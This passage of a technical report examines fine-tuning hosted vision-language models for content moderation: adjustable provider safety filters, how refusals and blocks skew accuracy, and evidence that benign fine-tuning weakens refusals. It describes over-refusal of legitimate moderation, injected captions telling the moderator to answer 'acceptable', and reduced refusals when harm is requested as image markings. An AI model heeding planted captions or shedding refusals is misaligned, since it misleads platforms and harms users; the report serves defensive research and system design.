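Customers with an approved business use can get settings that permit one of three combinations of content: security alone; safety, sensitive content and fairness together; or all four. They can't permit nudity without also permitting weapons and bullying. The security-only option would be of little use to a social network, so most moderation teams would need one of the two broader combinations. Graphic violence isn't on the list, so a team would have to ask AWS how it treats a photograph like the one of the street fight.

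Moderation uses have a fair chance of approval, because AWS said the settings are for processing sensitive content as well as generating it. Customers apply through their AWS account manager. Controls that prevent harm to children and preserve privacy stay on in every case.

The settings are available only in AWS's Northern Virginia region, through on-demand deployment of custom models. This suggests that a setting applies to a deployed model as a whole, whereas Gemini's can change with every request. AWS names only Nova Lite and Nova Pro, so a team planning to tune a Nova 2 model would need to check whether the settings cover it. AWS also doesn't specify whether the settings change the core model's refusals or only relax the output model. For a moderator that answers in one word, refusals are probably the bigger obstacle, since an output model would be unlikely to block the word "violent".

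### OpenAI's models on Azure and elsewhere

Microsoft's filter for OpenAI's models on Azure covers hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence, the category that fits the street fight. *Content filtering annotations* lists four severity levels, which are safe, low, medium and high. *Content filtering in Azure AI Studio* describes separate controls for the input prompt, so the filter can act before the model answers.

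Any customer can move the thresholds between low, medium and high. Microsoft requires approval to turn the filters partly or fully off. Only "managed customers" can apply for full control, and Microsoft says customers can't currently become managed. The least restrictive setting open to a new customer therefore still blocks high-severity content. This is a problem for moderation, because the most graphic posts are those a platform most needs to find.

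Approved customers can also set the filter to annotate content without blocking it, which is similar to BLOCK_NONE on Gemini. Microsoft attaches filter settings to a model deployment, so comparing two settings means changing the configuration or setting up a second deployment. The approval doesn't extend to training, as Ayala found when Microsoft's data screening stopped a training job over violent examples.

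These controls apply only to customers who use OpenAI's models through Microsoft. OpenAI's own guide to image fine-tuning describes a setting for image detail but no adjustable safety filter. A team with access to OpenAI's own fine-tuning service should assume it can't change the filtering unless OpenAI grants an exception, as it has for some customers' training images.

### Monitoring with the filters off

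A provider can still monitor a platform that turns off every adjustable filter. Google Cloud uses automated classifiers to detect possible violations of Google's usage policies. If they flag suspicious activity, Google may store the customer's prompts for up to 90 days and have employees read them. It may then contact the customer, and it can suspend or terminate access if the problem continues or is severe. Customers with a separate Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt from this logging by default.

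According to Google's *Additional usage policies* for the Developer API, automated systems scan for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content, which is much of what a moderation team sends. Google keeps prompts and outputs for 55 days. Its responses range from emailing the customer to closing the account, which can also end the customer's access to other Google services.

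On Azure, Microsoft considers how often harmful content appears in a customer's prompts and responses, and how severe it is. A platform that checks 10,000 posts a day would send about 270 violations if 2.7% of the posts broke the rules, as in the random Bluesky sample. The share of violating posts will be much higher if the platform sends only posts that users have reported. From these numbers alone, its moderation could look like persistent abuse.

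Neither of Google's policies has a specific exemption for content moderation. Human reviewers can correct a mistaken flag, but in doing so they may read posts that the platform's users meant to keep private. A team would do well to describe its work to the provider before sending the first large batch, and to ask in writing whether the provider will store the images.

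## How refused and blocked items change the measured accuracy

Suppose a platform sends 1,000 posts to a hosted model and gets 950 labels back. The model refuses some of the other 50, and a safety filter blocks the rest. Coverage, the share of items that get a usable label, is 95%. Calculating the system's accuracy requires deciding how to score the 50 posts without a label.

### Three scoring rules

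Researchers have used at least three rules:

- Drop the missing items and score only the ones the model labelled.
- Count them as harmful, on the assumption that harmful content caused the refusal or block.
- Count them as errors, whatever the correct label was.

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 posts violate the policy, and the 50 missing posts are 40 violations and 10 harmless posts. Among the 950 labelled posts, the model catches 48 of the 60 violations and wrongly flags 45 of the 890 harmless posts.

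| | Dropped | Counted as harmful | Counted as errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 893 of 950 | 933 of 1,000 | 893 of 1,000 |
| Accuracy | 94.0% | 93.3% | 89.3% |
| Precision | 51.6% | 61.5% | 51.6% |
| Recall | 80% | 88% | 48% |
| Macro F1 | 79.7% | 84.3% | 73.0% |

In the last column, a missing label counts as a miss for the post's true class but not as a false alarm for the other class. *Case as Judge* scored abstentions the same way.

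Accuracy doesn't change much, because only 5% of the posts are missing. Recall varies enormously, because those posts include 40% of the violations.

The best way to count unlabelled posts depends on what the platform does with them. If it removes them automatically, counting them as harmful describes the outcome correctly. If it leaves them up, it is in effect labelling them harmless, which gives a recall of 48% and an accuracy of 90.3%. Counting them as errors measures the share of all posts the model labelled correctly, but it matches neither policy, since each policy handles either the violations or the harmless posts correctly. Dropping them from the calculation makes sense if people review every unlabelled post, but then the platform also needs to know how many there are.

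### The best and worst possible accuracy

Let $c$ be the coverage and $a$ the accuracy on the labelled items. If every missing item had received a label, the accuracy $A$ on the whole test set would have been somewhere in the range

$$ca \;\le\; A \;\le\; ca + (1-c)$$

The lower limit counts every missing label as wrong, and the upper limit counts every one as right. In the example, the range is 89.3% to 94.3%. The range widens quickly as coverage falls. If a paper reports 90% accuracy at 70% coverage, the model's accuracy on all items could be anywhere from 63% to 93%.

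Counting missing items as harmful gives

$$A_{\text{harmful}} = ca + (1-c)h$$

where $h$ is the share of missing items that really are harmful. This is higher than $a$, the score from dropping them, only if $h$ is higher than $a$. In the example, 80% of the missing posts are violations and the accuracy on the rest is 94%, so counting them as harmful slightly lowers accuracy even though it raises recall.

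Recall has similar limits, but they depend on the share of violations the model labelled rather than on its overall coverage. The model labelled 95% of all items but only 60% of the violations. It caught 80% of the violations it labelled, so recall is at least 48%, and could be as high as 88% if it would have caught all the others.

### Why dropping items can mislead

If refusals and blocks occurred at random, dropping the affected posts would only make the test set smaller. When they mostly affect violating posts, dropping those posts also makes the test set less harmful and probably easier.

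Dropping missing items can make fine-tuning seem to hurt performance. Suppose a tuned model gives the same 950 answers as the base model and also labels the other 50 posts, getting 25 of the 40 violations and 5 of the 10 harmless posts right. Its accuracy is 92.3% (923 of 1,000). A researcher who dropped the base model's missing items would report that tuning had reduced accuracy from 94.0% to 92.3% and recall from 80% to 73%, although the tuned model labelled 30 more posts correctly.

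Accuracy would also decline, from 93.3%, if the base model's missing items were counted as harmful, because the refusals and blocks happened to detect violations fairly well. It would improve, from 89.3%, only if the missing items were counted as errors.

### GPT-4o mini and the Hateful Memes

In *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025) tested GPT-4o mini, without fine-tuning, on 500 memes from the Hateful Memes Challenge, a dataset that includes pairs in which changing only the image or only the text makes a hateful meme harmless. They asked the model to describe the image and the text, explain how they interact, give a confidence score and end with "Hateful" or "Not Hateful". Of the 487 memes left after they discarded unusable items, the model refused 144 (30%).

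The paper says that its scores cover only the 343 memes the model answered, and it labels this table as excluding refusals:

| | Predicted not hateful | Predicted hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Not hateful | 258 | 104 |
| Hateful | 12 | 113 |

The four numbers add up to 487, not 343. According to an appendix, the researchers classified every refusal as hateful, with a default confidence of 0.9, which probably explains the difference. If so, 144 of the 217 "hateful" predictions were refusals, and GPT-4o mini itself classified only 73 memes as hateful.

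The table gives a recall of 90.4%, a precision of 52.1% and an accuracy of 76.2%. Labelling every meme harmless would have given an accuracy of 74.3%. Selvanayagam and Kurti take the high recall and low precision to mean that the model flags memes aggressively. But at least 31 of the 104 false alarms must have been refusals, and possibly all were, so the scoring rule may have created much of this pattern.

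The paper doesn't give the number of refused memes that were hateful, but the table limits it to between 40 and 113. The other scoring rules therefore give these ranges:

| | If 40 refused memes were hateful | If 113 were |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, refusals dropped | 96.5% | 75.2% |
| Recall, refusals dropped | 85.9% | 0% |
| Accuracy, refusals counted as errors | 68.0% | 53.0% |

The published table is thus consistent with both an excellent classifier that often refuses and one that never correctly identified a hateful meme. The model's actual performance is presumably somewhere in between. It did refuse hateful memes more often than harmless ones, at least 32% compared with at most 29%.

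### What caused the refusals

Selvanayagam and Kurti then resent the image from each refused meme without the separate text and asked the model to analyse its content. The model refused 72 images and answered for the other 72. They attributed the original refusals to the image in the first group and to the text in the second. They concluded that separate image and text filters stop memes before the model can process the image and text together.

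The experiment can't establish that, because there are four possible causes and the test has only two outcomes.

| What is enough to cause a refusal | Result for the image alone | Recorded cause |
|---|---|---|
| The image | Refused | Image |
| The text | Answered | Text |
| Either one | Refused | Image |
| Only the combination | Answered | Text |

The last row matters most. If the model refused because it understood how a harmless image and a harmless caption combined into an insult, the experiment would misclassify the refusal as the result of a text filter that ignores context. Also sending the text without the image would have distinguished the two causes.

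The memes have their captions printed on them, and the paper doesn't mention removing them, so a slur in a caption could have caused a refusal that the researchers attributed to the image. The request also changed from identifying hateful memes to analysing an image, which might have made a refusal less likely.

Chance could also explain the even split. The researchers sent each image once and didn't resend the complete memes. If the image caused every refusal, but the model refused the same image only half the time, the expected result would also be 72 and 72.

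It is also unclear whether a filter was involved. GPT-4o mini replied with apologies such as "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that", which suggests trained refusals. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that generate images, classifies such replies as refusals by the model. But a provider could return the same kind of apology when a filter blocks something.

### GPT-5 refuses hateful posts twice as often

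Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Sum of Its Parts*, provide evidence that combining an image with text can cause a refusal. They tested models on 1,178 posts containing both, 462 of them hateful. Each post has three labels: one for the text, one for the image and one for the two together. Annotators chose the combined label, and other AI models supplied the separate ones.

When GPT-5 had to choose between five kinds of hate and "not hate", it refused to classify 261 posts. It refused 1 of about 361 posts in which the text, the image and the combination were all harmless, but 34 of about 99 in which the text and the image were harmless separately but hateful together. In the GPT-4o mini experiment, such refusals would probably have ended up in the text column. GPT-5 is a different model, but this is the kind of case that the experiment assumed would not occur.

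GPT-5 also refused 46 of about 119 posts in which the image made hateful text harmless, such as a slur quoted to condemn it. When the text and the image were both hateful but the combination was harmless, it refused 44 of about 66 posts. A platform that removed every refused post would therefore take down a lot of satire and criticism of hate.

In a separate test with a yes-or-no question, GPT-5 refused 259 posts, which Sun and colleagues excluded from the scores. The post counts that fit the published accuracy, recall and F1 imply that the model refused 147 of the 462 hateful posts (32%) and 112 of the 716 harmless ones (16%). These counts are enough to apply all three rules to real data.

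| GPT-5, yes-or-no question | Dropped | Counted as harmful | Counted as errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.3% | 70.5% | 58.0% |
| Recall | 68.3% | 78.4% | 46.5% |
| Macro F1 | 72.2% | 70.2% | 62.9% |

The rule for counting refusals also changes which model scores higher. GPT-5 mini refused nothing and had an accuracy of 67.6%, which is lower than GPT-5's if refusals are dropped and higher if they count as errors. In the test with six categories, GPT-5 had the highest accuracy of nine prompted models, at 80.5%. Counting refusals as errors lowers its accuracy to 62.6% and its rank to eighth. Counting a refusal as harmful in that test would require choosing a category, such as racist or sexist, and the refusal gives no basis for that choice.

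Excluding refusals from the accuracy calculation understated the benefit of the researchers' own method, in which another model argued that a post was hateful or harmless before GPT-5 gave a verdict. In the yes-or-no test, refusals fell from 259 to 81, and the reported accuracy rose by 13.7 points, from 74.3% to 88.1%. With refusals counted as errors, accuracy rose by 24 points, from 58.0% to 82.0%.

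### How often models fail to return a label

Refusals and blocks are much rarer in some other classification studies. *Harm or Humor* (Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues, 2026) asked models to classify jokes, including 6,005 memes, as harmful or safe. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on text posts from Bluesky. *GMP* (2026), another text benchmark, asked models which of 12 policies a text violated. The table compares these three studies with the two above.

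| Study | Model | Items | No usable label | Scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selvanayagam and Kurti | GPT-4o mini | 487 memes | 30% | Harmful |
| Sun and colleagues | GPT-5 | 1,178 posts with images | 22% | Dropped |
| Sun and colleagues | Five other GPT and Gemini models | 1,178 posts with images | 0% | None needed |
| Sharshar and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 6,005 memes | 0.22% | Harmful |
| Sharshar and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | 6,005 memes | 0.30% | Harmful |
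| Chou and colleagues | GPT-5 on Azure | About 1,300 text posts | 10% | Harmful |
| *GMP* | gpt-oss-20b | 1,400 texts | 92% | Model left out |

In *Harm or Humor*, between 0.03% and 0.50% of items had a blocked or empty response, depending on the model and the type of content. Sharshar and colleagues count these items as harmful and call this conservative. This scoring is generous when most items are harmful, as 86% of their videos were, but it affects too few items to change the measured accuracy much.

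They also suggest that blocks contributed to Gemini 3 Pro's lower scores, but blocks could have lowered its accuracy on Arabic memes by at most 0.8 points. That accuracy was 56.4%, compared with 70.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro had only 18 blocks across all the memes, and the 0.8-point limit assumes that every one was a harmless meme among the 2,304 Arabic ones. Its main weakness was missing harmful memes, and counting blocks as harmful can only reduce those misses.

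The Bluesky study shows how a provider's filter can affect a model's score. In the test for rude posts, Azure's filter flagged 136 posts for GPT-5, 138 for GPT-4o and 138 for Grok 4, which comes from a different company. The similar counts suggest that the filter was reacting to the posts rather than the models. Google's filter flagged one post for Gemini. Because Chou and colleagues counted flagged posts as violations, about a tenth of the labels credited to each model on Azure came from the filter. The study dropped answers that exceeded a length limit, which happened only with open-weight models, so it scored failures by different rules for proprietary and open-weight models.

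The 92% refusal rate for gpt-oss-20b in *GMP* probably includes some failures that were not refusals. The benchmark counts any failure to produce a valid answer as a refusal, and the most common failure was an empty response. When Chou and colleagues asked the same model a simple yes-or-no question, it failed to finish within the limit on only 60 posts across three tests, and they list no refusals. The two studies used different texts, but *GMP* also required a structured answer with labels, a reason and a confidence score, so some of the empty responses may have been technical failures.

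Repeating failed requests helps to separate technical errors from blocks. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026), a study of image editing, reran requests three times if they had returned temporary errors, which eliminated all the technical errors for Google's and OpenAI's systems. An Alibaba service kept returning "404" errors with no clear cause, so the study counted them as blocks. *OutSafe-Bench* (2025) keeps written refusals as a separate category but deletes empty outputs. Since Gemini's filters return empty answers, deleting them would hide Gemini's blocks.

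A filter may not block the same item every time. *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs LLaMA on Multilingual Sentiment Analysis* (Buscemi and Proverbio, 2024) had Gemini Pro rate, in ten languages, how happy the writers of 20 short texts were. The study left the filters on their default setting and omitted blocked answers from the ratings. The filter nearly always blocked a restaurant review in which the waiter shoots someone, so the average rating for that text came from the few answers that got through.

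A sarcastic comment about eating where the neighbourhood bullies hang out was blocked in all ten Japanese runs and none of the Chinese ones. In the other languages, the filter blocked only some runs. The researchers attribute this to randomness in the safety assessment. But the model also had to explain each rating, so the filter may have reacted to differences in the explanations. A one-word label would leave less room for such variation.

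Refusal rates from other tasks are a poor substitute for measuring refusals in moderation. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) found refusal rates from 2.7% to 32.5% across nine models asked to rewrite hate speech without the hate. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found that models produced harmful output for about half of the harmful texts they were asked to translate. The other half could include toned-down translations as well as refusals, so this doesn't give a refusal rate. In *GMP*, which tested moderation itself, gpt-oss-120b failed to give a usable answer for 13% to 46% of texts, depending on which of four sets of rules it had to apply.

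All of these rates are for models that weren't fine-tuned on the task. Training on labels should make refusals rarer, but the Arabic meme study doesn't show by how much. The scores for its tuned Gemini model are consistent with a full set of 606 labels, so AlDahoul and Zaki don't seem to have dropped any memes. We can't tell from the published scores whether the model answered every time or they assigned a label to each refusal.

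## Whether to switch safety filters off for a fine-tuned moderator

Google Cloud tells moderation teams to turn Gemini's adjustable filters off so that they don't interfere, and the Arabic meme study did so. The argument for this has three premises:

- A moderator must read the material that filters stop.
- A block tells the platform less than a policy label does.
- A one-word answer can do little harm.

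If all three are true, blocking lowers accuracy without protecting anyone. They mostly hold for a model that only outputs labels, but the exceptions affect how a team should build the system around it.

### Reading what filters stop

A filter that checks the input can block a hateful meme before the model labels it. A filter that checks only the answer will seldom block a label such as "hate", so leaving it on should reduce accuracy only slightly, though it also offers little protection. The case for switching filters off is therefore much stronger for input filters, such as the ones Microsoft applies on Azure.

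Child sexual abuse material shouldn't reach the model at all. Sending it to another company can itself be a crime, and Google's fixed filter would normally block it anyway. Platforms commonly compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and they should do this before sending anything to the hosted model. The check will miss images that nobody has catalogued yet, so the platform also needs trained staff and a legal procedure for them. The hate and harassment filters serve a different purpose, so none of this is a reason to keep them on.

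### What a block tells the platform

A block reflects the provider's harm categories, not the platform's policy. Bluesky distinguishes "rude" from "threat", for example, and a platform may want to hide a rude post but suspend the person who posted a threat. If the platform receives only a code showing that a filter stopped the answer, it can't tell which action to take.

A block is still some evidence of a violation, but it may be weak. As a rough guide, GPT-5 refused 32% of hateful posts and 16% of harmless ones. If 2.7% of a platform's posts broke the rules, a refusal at those rates would raise the probability of a violation only to about 5%.

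A team that wants the filter's ratings without having content blocked can use Gemini's BLOCK_NONE setting or Azure's annotation mode, if it has access to them.

### How much harm a short answer can do

A short answer can do harm if software acts on it, even though the word "violent" teaches nobody to build a weapon. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, tested five models on 15,401 harmful requests about images. They made each request twice, once for an answer in text and once for a point or box marking the answer in the image. One request asked which object to put on a conveyor belt so that it would roll off and injure someone. A robot could act on a box marking that object.

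The models refused an average of 63% of the requests involving direct harm when they had to answer in text, but only 19% when they had to mark the image. Gemini 3.5 Flash refused 8% of the marking requests.

A moderation label also triggers actions, such as deleting a post, and these cause harm when the label is wrong. A filter that scores the answer can't detect a wrong label, because it gives the word "violent" the same score whether the photograph shows a street fight or a wedding. So the premise still holds as an argument about filters, even though labels can do plenty of harm.

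The experiment also suggests that asking for a label could itself reduce refusals, because a label is more like a box than a paragraph. This is only a guess, since Shayegani and colleagues didn't test labels.

The case for switching filters off is much weaker for models that explain their decisions. Explanations can repeat a slur or describe a method of self-harm, and blocking them might be justified. But they can also be useful. Majumdar and colleagues asked models to justify their decisions and cite the relevant parts of Bluesky's policy, which helped to explain why models disagreed. When one model labelled a post rude and another labelled it safe, the first tended to cite the definition of rudeness and the second the exceptions to it. Such explanations would be useful when users appeal.

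One solution is to get the label with the filters off, then ask for the reason in a second request with the filters on. If the filters block the reason, the platform still has the label. However, the platform pays to process the image twice, and a reason written afterwards may not be what determined the label.

Images can also contain instructions. Someone could add a caption to a hateful meme telling the model to answer "acceptable", or to write something that isn't a label. The platform can catch the second kind of answer by accepting only labels on its list and sending everything else to a person. This check runs in the platform's own software, so it doesn't require a forced output format.

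An attacker could still flip a label, and filters for hate or harassment aren't designed to prevent that. A team can measure the problem by adding such captions to images with known labels and counting how many answers change.

### Who else can use the model

The moderator's endpoint accepts any prompt, so an employee or an intruder with the right credentials could use it for something other than moderation. The claim that blocking protects nobody leaves out such uses. The risk of them is probably the best reason to keep filters on, but whether filters would help depends on the provider.

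On Google Cloud, someone misusing the endpoint can turn off the filters in their own requests, regardless of the moderation team's setting. On Azure, turning off the filters for a deployment removes them for everyone who can call that deployment.

Restricting access works better in both cases. The team can put the model behind a small program that accepts an image, adds a fixed instruction and returns a label. Only that program has credentials for the endpoint, and its users can't write prompts. On Azure, the team should also reserve a separate deployment for moderation. With those restrictions and the check on answers, the adjustable filters add little protection for a label-only moderator. Without them, safety depends heavily on whether the tuned model still refuses harmful requests.

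### Fine-tuning can weaken refusals

The team wants fine-tuning to make the model refuse less often when asked to label images, but the tuned model might also refuse fewer harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety by accident. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 both complied with more harmful requests after training on Alpaca and Dolly, two ordinary collections of instructions with helpful answers. The effect was smaller than after training on harmful examples, and it varied with the training settings.

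Unlike those answers, each moderation label is either right or wrong. In *Do as I do (Safely)*, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) tested training data of this kind, including true-or-false and multiple-choice questions, and concluded that well-intentioned users are unlikely to end up with a harmful model.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, dispute that conclusion. They trained three text models on seven tasks. A tenfold higher learning rate made each model more likely to produce harmful answers after training on most of the tasks. The higher rate also generally improved task accuracy, so a team that chooses its settings by accuracy alone could pick the ones that weaken refusals most. Mistral 7B started with the weakest refusals, and they weakened substantially even at the lower rate. Google's customers don't know the underlying learning rate, so they can't tell how close it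 is to either rate in the study.

The largest comparison supports a middle position. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) covers 138 tuned versions of eight text models. The table includes seven of the models, each trained with adapters three times on every dataset. A run counts as weakening refusals if the model's compliance rate on harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points.

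| Training data | Runs that weakened refusals (of 21) |
|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 21 |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 18 |
| Code-Alpaca (programming instructions) | 15 |
| GSM8K (maths problems) | 3 |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 0 |

All three GSM8K cases involved OLMo-2-13B, whose compliance rose by 23 to 35 points. Data with a definite right answer therefore seems much safer on average, but a team's own model could be another exception.

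Cao and colleagues also checked whether the models could still recognise harm. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of each original model and applied them unchanged to the tuned versions. At the end of a request, the classifiers separated harmful requests from harmless ones about as well as before in all 138 models, including those that now complied with most harmful requests. Just before the answer began, however, harmful requests looked more like harmless ones than they had before tuning. Recognition declined more on requests from other sources, but still much less than refusals did. This is encouraging for moderation because it suggests that a model can stop refusing without losing the ability to tell what is harmful. However, the tests used text requests, not hateful images.

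### Evidence from models that read images

There is much less research on vision-language models. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which training on images and text weakened safety by making models too willing to comply.

Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, trained Gemma 3 4B to give racist answers to questions about photographs of faces. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions as well. With an adapter rank of 8, Google's default for Flash models, it scored 39 out of 100 for harmful behaviour on questions with ordinary photographs and only 1 on text questions. (Each score uses the worst of three answers.)

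A moderator's training data is very different, because the correct output for a racist meme is the label "hate" rather than more racist content, so the study is a weak guide to how much harm label training would do. It is still a good reason to test a tuned model with images, because a text-only test would have missed nearly all of the problem at that rank.

### What this implies for a model trained on labels

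The closest evidence comes from *Multitask Mayhem* (Jan, AlDahoul and colleagues, 2024), whose team included both researchers from the Arabic meme study. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the open-weight Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 harmless examples of stock market news labelled by sentiment. They then sent the models 205 harmful requests of four types: writing text, writing code, translating and classifying. The classification requests asked the model to choose from a list, for example to pick which group of people fits a stereotype.

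After this training, Gemini answered 55% of the harmful classification requests, up from 23%. It still answered none of the requests for harmful text, and it answered slightly fewer of the code and translation requests than before. GPT-4o mini's rate on classification rose from 52% to 54%. There were only about 55 classification requests, so GPT-4o mini's rise could easily be chance, but Gemini's is far too large for that.

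So label training can make a hosted model more likely to choose from a list without making it more likely to write harmful text. This might partly benefit a moderator, because a model that answers more questions about offensive material could also refuse less often to label hateful memes. But the change in Llama 3.1 went beyond classification, as the share of harmful translation requests it answered rose from 29% to 69%. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) also found that two open-weight text models complied with more harmful requests after training on SST2, a set of sentences labelled by sentiment.

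These classification datasets were all harmless, but a moderator trains on images that its base model may refuse to label. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that training a model to answer harmless inputs it used to refuse can also make it more likely to answer harmful requests, unless a narrow feature of the training data is enough to explain the change. A fixed moderation instruction might be such a feature, since the model could learn to answer only when it sees that instruction, but nobody seems to have tested this.

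A common remedy is to add examples of harmful requests paired with refusals to the training data. When Jan and colleagues added a set of these equal to 20% of the original data, the share of harmful classification requests that tuned Gemini answered fell from 55% to 18%, and it still answered practically all of the harmless sentiment questions. A moderation team has reason to be careful with this method, because the added examples teach the model to refuse classification questions that look harmful, and a request to label a hateful meme looks similar.

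The choice of examples also matters. In the *DataRx* experiments, adding randomly chosen examples from one public safety dataset, in an amount equal to 1% of the training data, raised Llama 3's average rate of harmful answers from 20% to 59%. A moderation team could reasonably restrict access first and add refusals only if tests show a need for them.

### The experiment that would settle it

Measuring the trade-off requires testing both the base model and the tuned model with filters off and on. No published study seems to have tested all four combinations on a hosted vision-language model used for moderation. Jan and colleagues come closest, but they applied filters to the tuned hosted models only after adding safety data, and they didn't measure moderation accuracy.

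They did test all four combinations on Llama 3.1, using Llama Guard 3 as the filter. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the system answered. "Tuned" means trained on the stock market labels.

| Type of request | Base, filter off | Base, filter on | Tuned, filter off | Tuned, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing text | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Writing code | 39.2 | 5.9 | 37.3 | 6.0 |
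| Translating | 29.4 | 23.5 | 68.6 | 29.4 |
| Classifying | 80.4 | 65.5 | 87.3 | 67.3 |

The value of having all four is that they show whether the filter matters more after tuning. If $B$ is a result for the base model and $T$ for the tuned one, the extra effect is

$$(T_{\text{off}} - T_{\text{on}}) - (B_{\text{off}} - B_{\text{on}})$$

For translation, the difference is $39.2 - 5.9 = 33.3$ percentage points, so the filter stopped much more after tuning than before. For classification, the difference is only about 5 points. Someone who tested only the base model would have thought the filter was nearly useless for translation.

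A moderation team could run the same comparison on its own images. Every combination should use the same instruction, test images, and thinking and temperature settings, to avoid the uncertainty about prompts in the Arabic meme study. The runs with filters off show what the model does by itself. Google tested its Gemma 4 models without filters for this reason, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026).

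For each combination, the team would record three things:

- coverage, separately for violations and harmless images, with refusals and blocks counted separately
- macro F1, with missing labels counted as errors and also according to what the platform does with unlabelled posts
- the answers to harmful requests that have nothing to do with moderation, some in text and some with images

For the last of these, the team should leave out the moderation instruction, because a person misusing the model would do so. The scoring also needs to account for answers that neither refuse nor help, such as a tuned moderator replying "hate" to a request for a phishing email. A test that treats every answer without an apology as compliance would count that reply as a failure. Cao and colleagues sorted answers into refusals, deflections, compliance and incoherent text, and a moderation team could add categories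 for stray labels and blocks. The team could also include a few harmless requests to check whether the model can still do anything except label. It should warn the provider about this test too.

One training job isn't enough to judge how safe a fine-tuned model is. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained small open-weight models five times, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. The models in the 2026 comparison differed by up to 26 points between seeds.

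Testing three tuned models and the base model on 2,000 images, with filters on and off, would take 16,000 requests, which most platforms could afford. If 500 of the images are violations and the filters block none of them, the true rate of blocked violations is probably below 0.6%, and the team could leave the filters on and lose almost no labels. If the filters block 5% of the violations and hardly any harmless images, switching them off would recover labels for the images the platform most needs to classify. The team could then use the answers to the unrelated requests to judge how strictly the platform has to control access.

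## Prompting and open-weight models as alternatives

Instead of fine-tuning a hosted model, a moderation team can write its policy into a hosted model's prompt, or download an open-weight model that it can run and train on its own hardware. On the Arabic memes, tuned Llama 3.2 came within about three points of tuned Gemini's macro F1, and prompted GPT-4o-mini came within about four, so the choice may depend on more than accuracy.

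| | Hosted model, fine-tuned | Hosted model, policy in the prompt | Open-weight model, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Can learn unwritten judgements from past decisions | Depends on what the policy states and whether the model follows it | Can learn from past decisions, but may start from a weaker model |
| Cost per item | Short prompt at a higher price | Long prompt at the normal price | Very low on busy hardware, high on idle hardware |
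| Changing a rule | New labels and another training job | Edit the text and test it | New labels and another training run |
| Filters | The provider's, only partly adjustable | The provider's, only partly adjustable | Only those the team adds |
| Permanence | Ends when the provider retires the base model | The policy text can move to another model | The team can keep the weights |

### The same model, prompted and tuned

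*Summarize, Judge, Refine* (Ahmed, Qin and Huang, 2026) compared prompting with fine-tuning on the same model at Meta. The model had to decide whether an advertisement misrepresented the web page it linked to. The prompted version received the policy and reasoned step by step. The tuned version used a rank-8 adapter trained on about 120,000 examples, most labelled by a larger model.

On about 2,000 expert-labeled advertisements, tuning raised F1 from 64.1% to 75.3% for legitimate advertisements and from 91.8% to 92.9% for misleading ones. Macro F1 rose from 78.0% to 84.1%. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. After weighting for how common each kind of advertisement is, the prompted model wrongly flagged 48% of legitimate advertisements and the tuned model 26%.

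This is a fairer test of tuning than the Arabic meme study, because the prompted model was given the policy. But few platforms have 120,000 labelled examples of one violation, and the gain from tuning on the few hundred examples that Google suggests could be much smaller.

### Harm that no single scene contains

A clip of rats followed by a clip of people at a border crossing can be a racist insult, though neither clip is offensive alone. For *Distributed Implicit Harm*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used AI video generators to make 9,725 short videos, some harmful in this way and others harmless but on similar subjects. The meaning depends on how the scenes combine in 6,742 of the videos, and on how the pictures combine with the sound in the rest.

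People had little trouble with these videos, but models did far worse, even when given a taxonomy that defined the unsafe categories. When the meaning came from the scenes, viewers judged the harmful videos harmful 96% of the time. Other viewers, who saw the scenes separately, did so only 2.5% of the time. The table covers the videos without sound.

| Model | Harmful, general prompt | Harmful, with taxonomy | Harmless, with taxonomy |
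|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.9% | 44.3% | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.7% | 38.3% | 99.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.2% | 14.5% | 100% |

Another model graded the answers and counted one as correct only if both the verdict and the reasoning were right. Recall could be higher than these figures for a platform that needs only the verdict, because correct verdicts with bad reasoning would also count.

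The taxonomy helped much less on real videos. On 128 harmful videos from TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, it raised Gemini's score from 32.8% to 35.2%, a gain of three videos. Using more than eight frames or a resolution above 480p also made little difference. The models apparently received enough visual information but failed to interpret it correctly. Google has since released newer Gemini models, which may do better.

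Training helped far more. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned open-weight Qwen3.5 models of five sizes on written explanations of the harm, then used reinforcement learning. The strongest models improved by more than 60 percentage points on harmful videos without getting worse on harmless ones. However, supervised fine-tuning alone only brought the models close to the best prompted ones. Reinforcement learning improved the larger models a lot but the smallest very little. A team that tried supervised fine-tuning on a hosted service might therefore be disappointed.

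### When a rule changes

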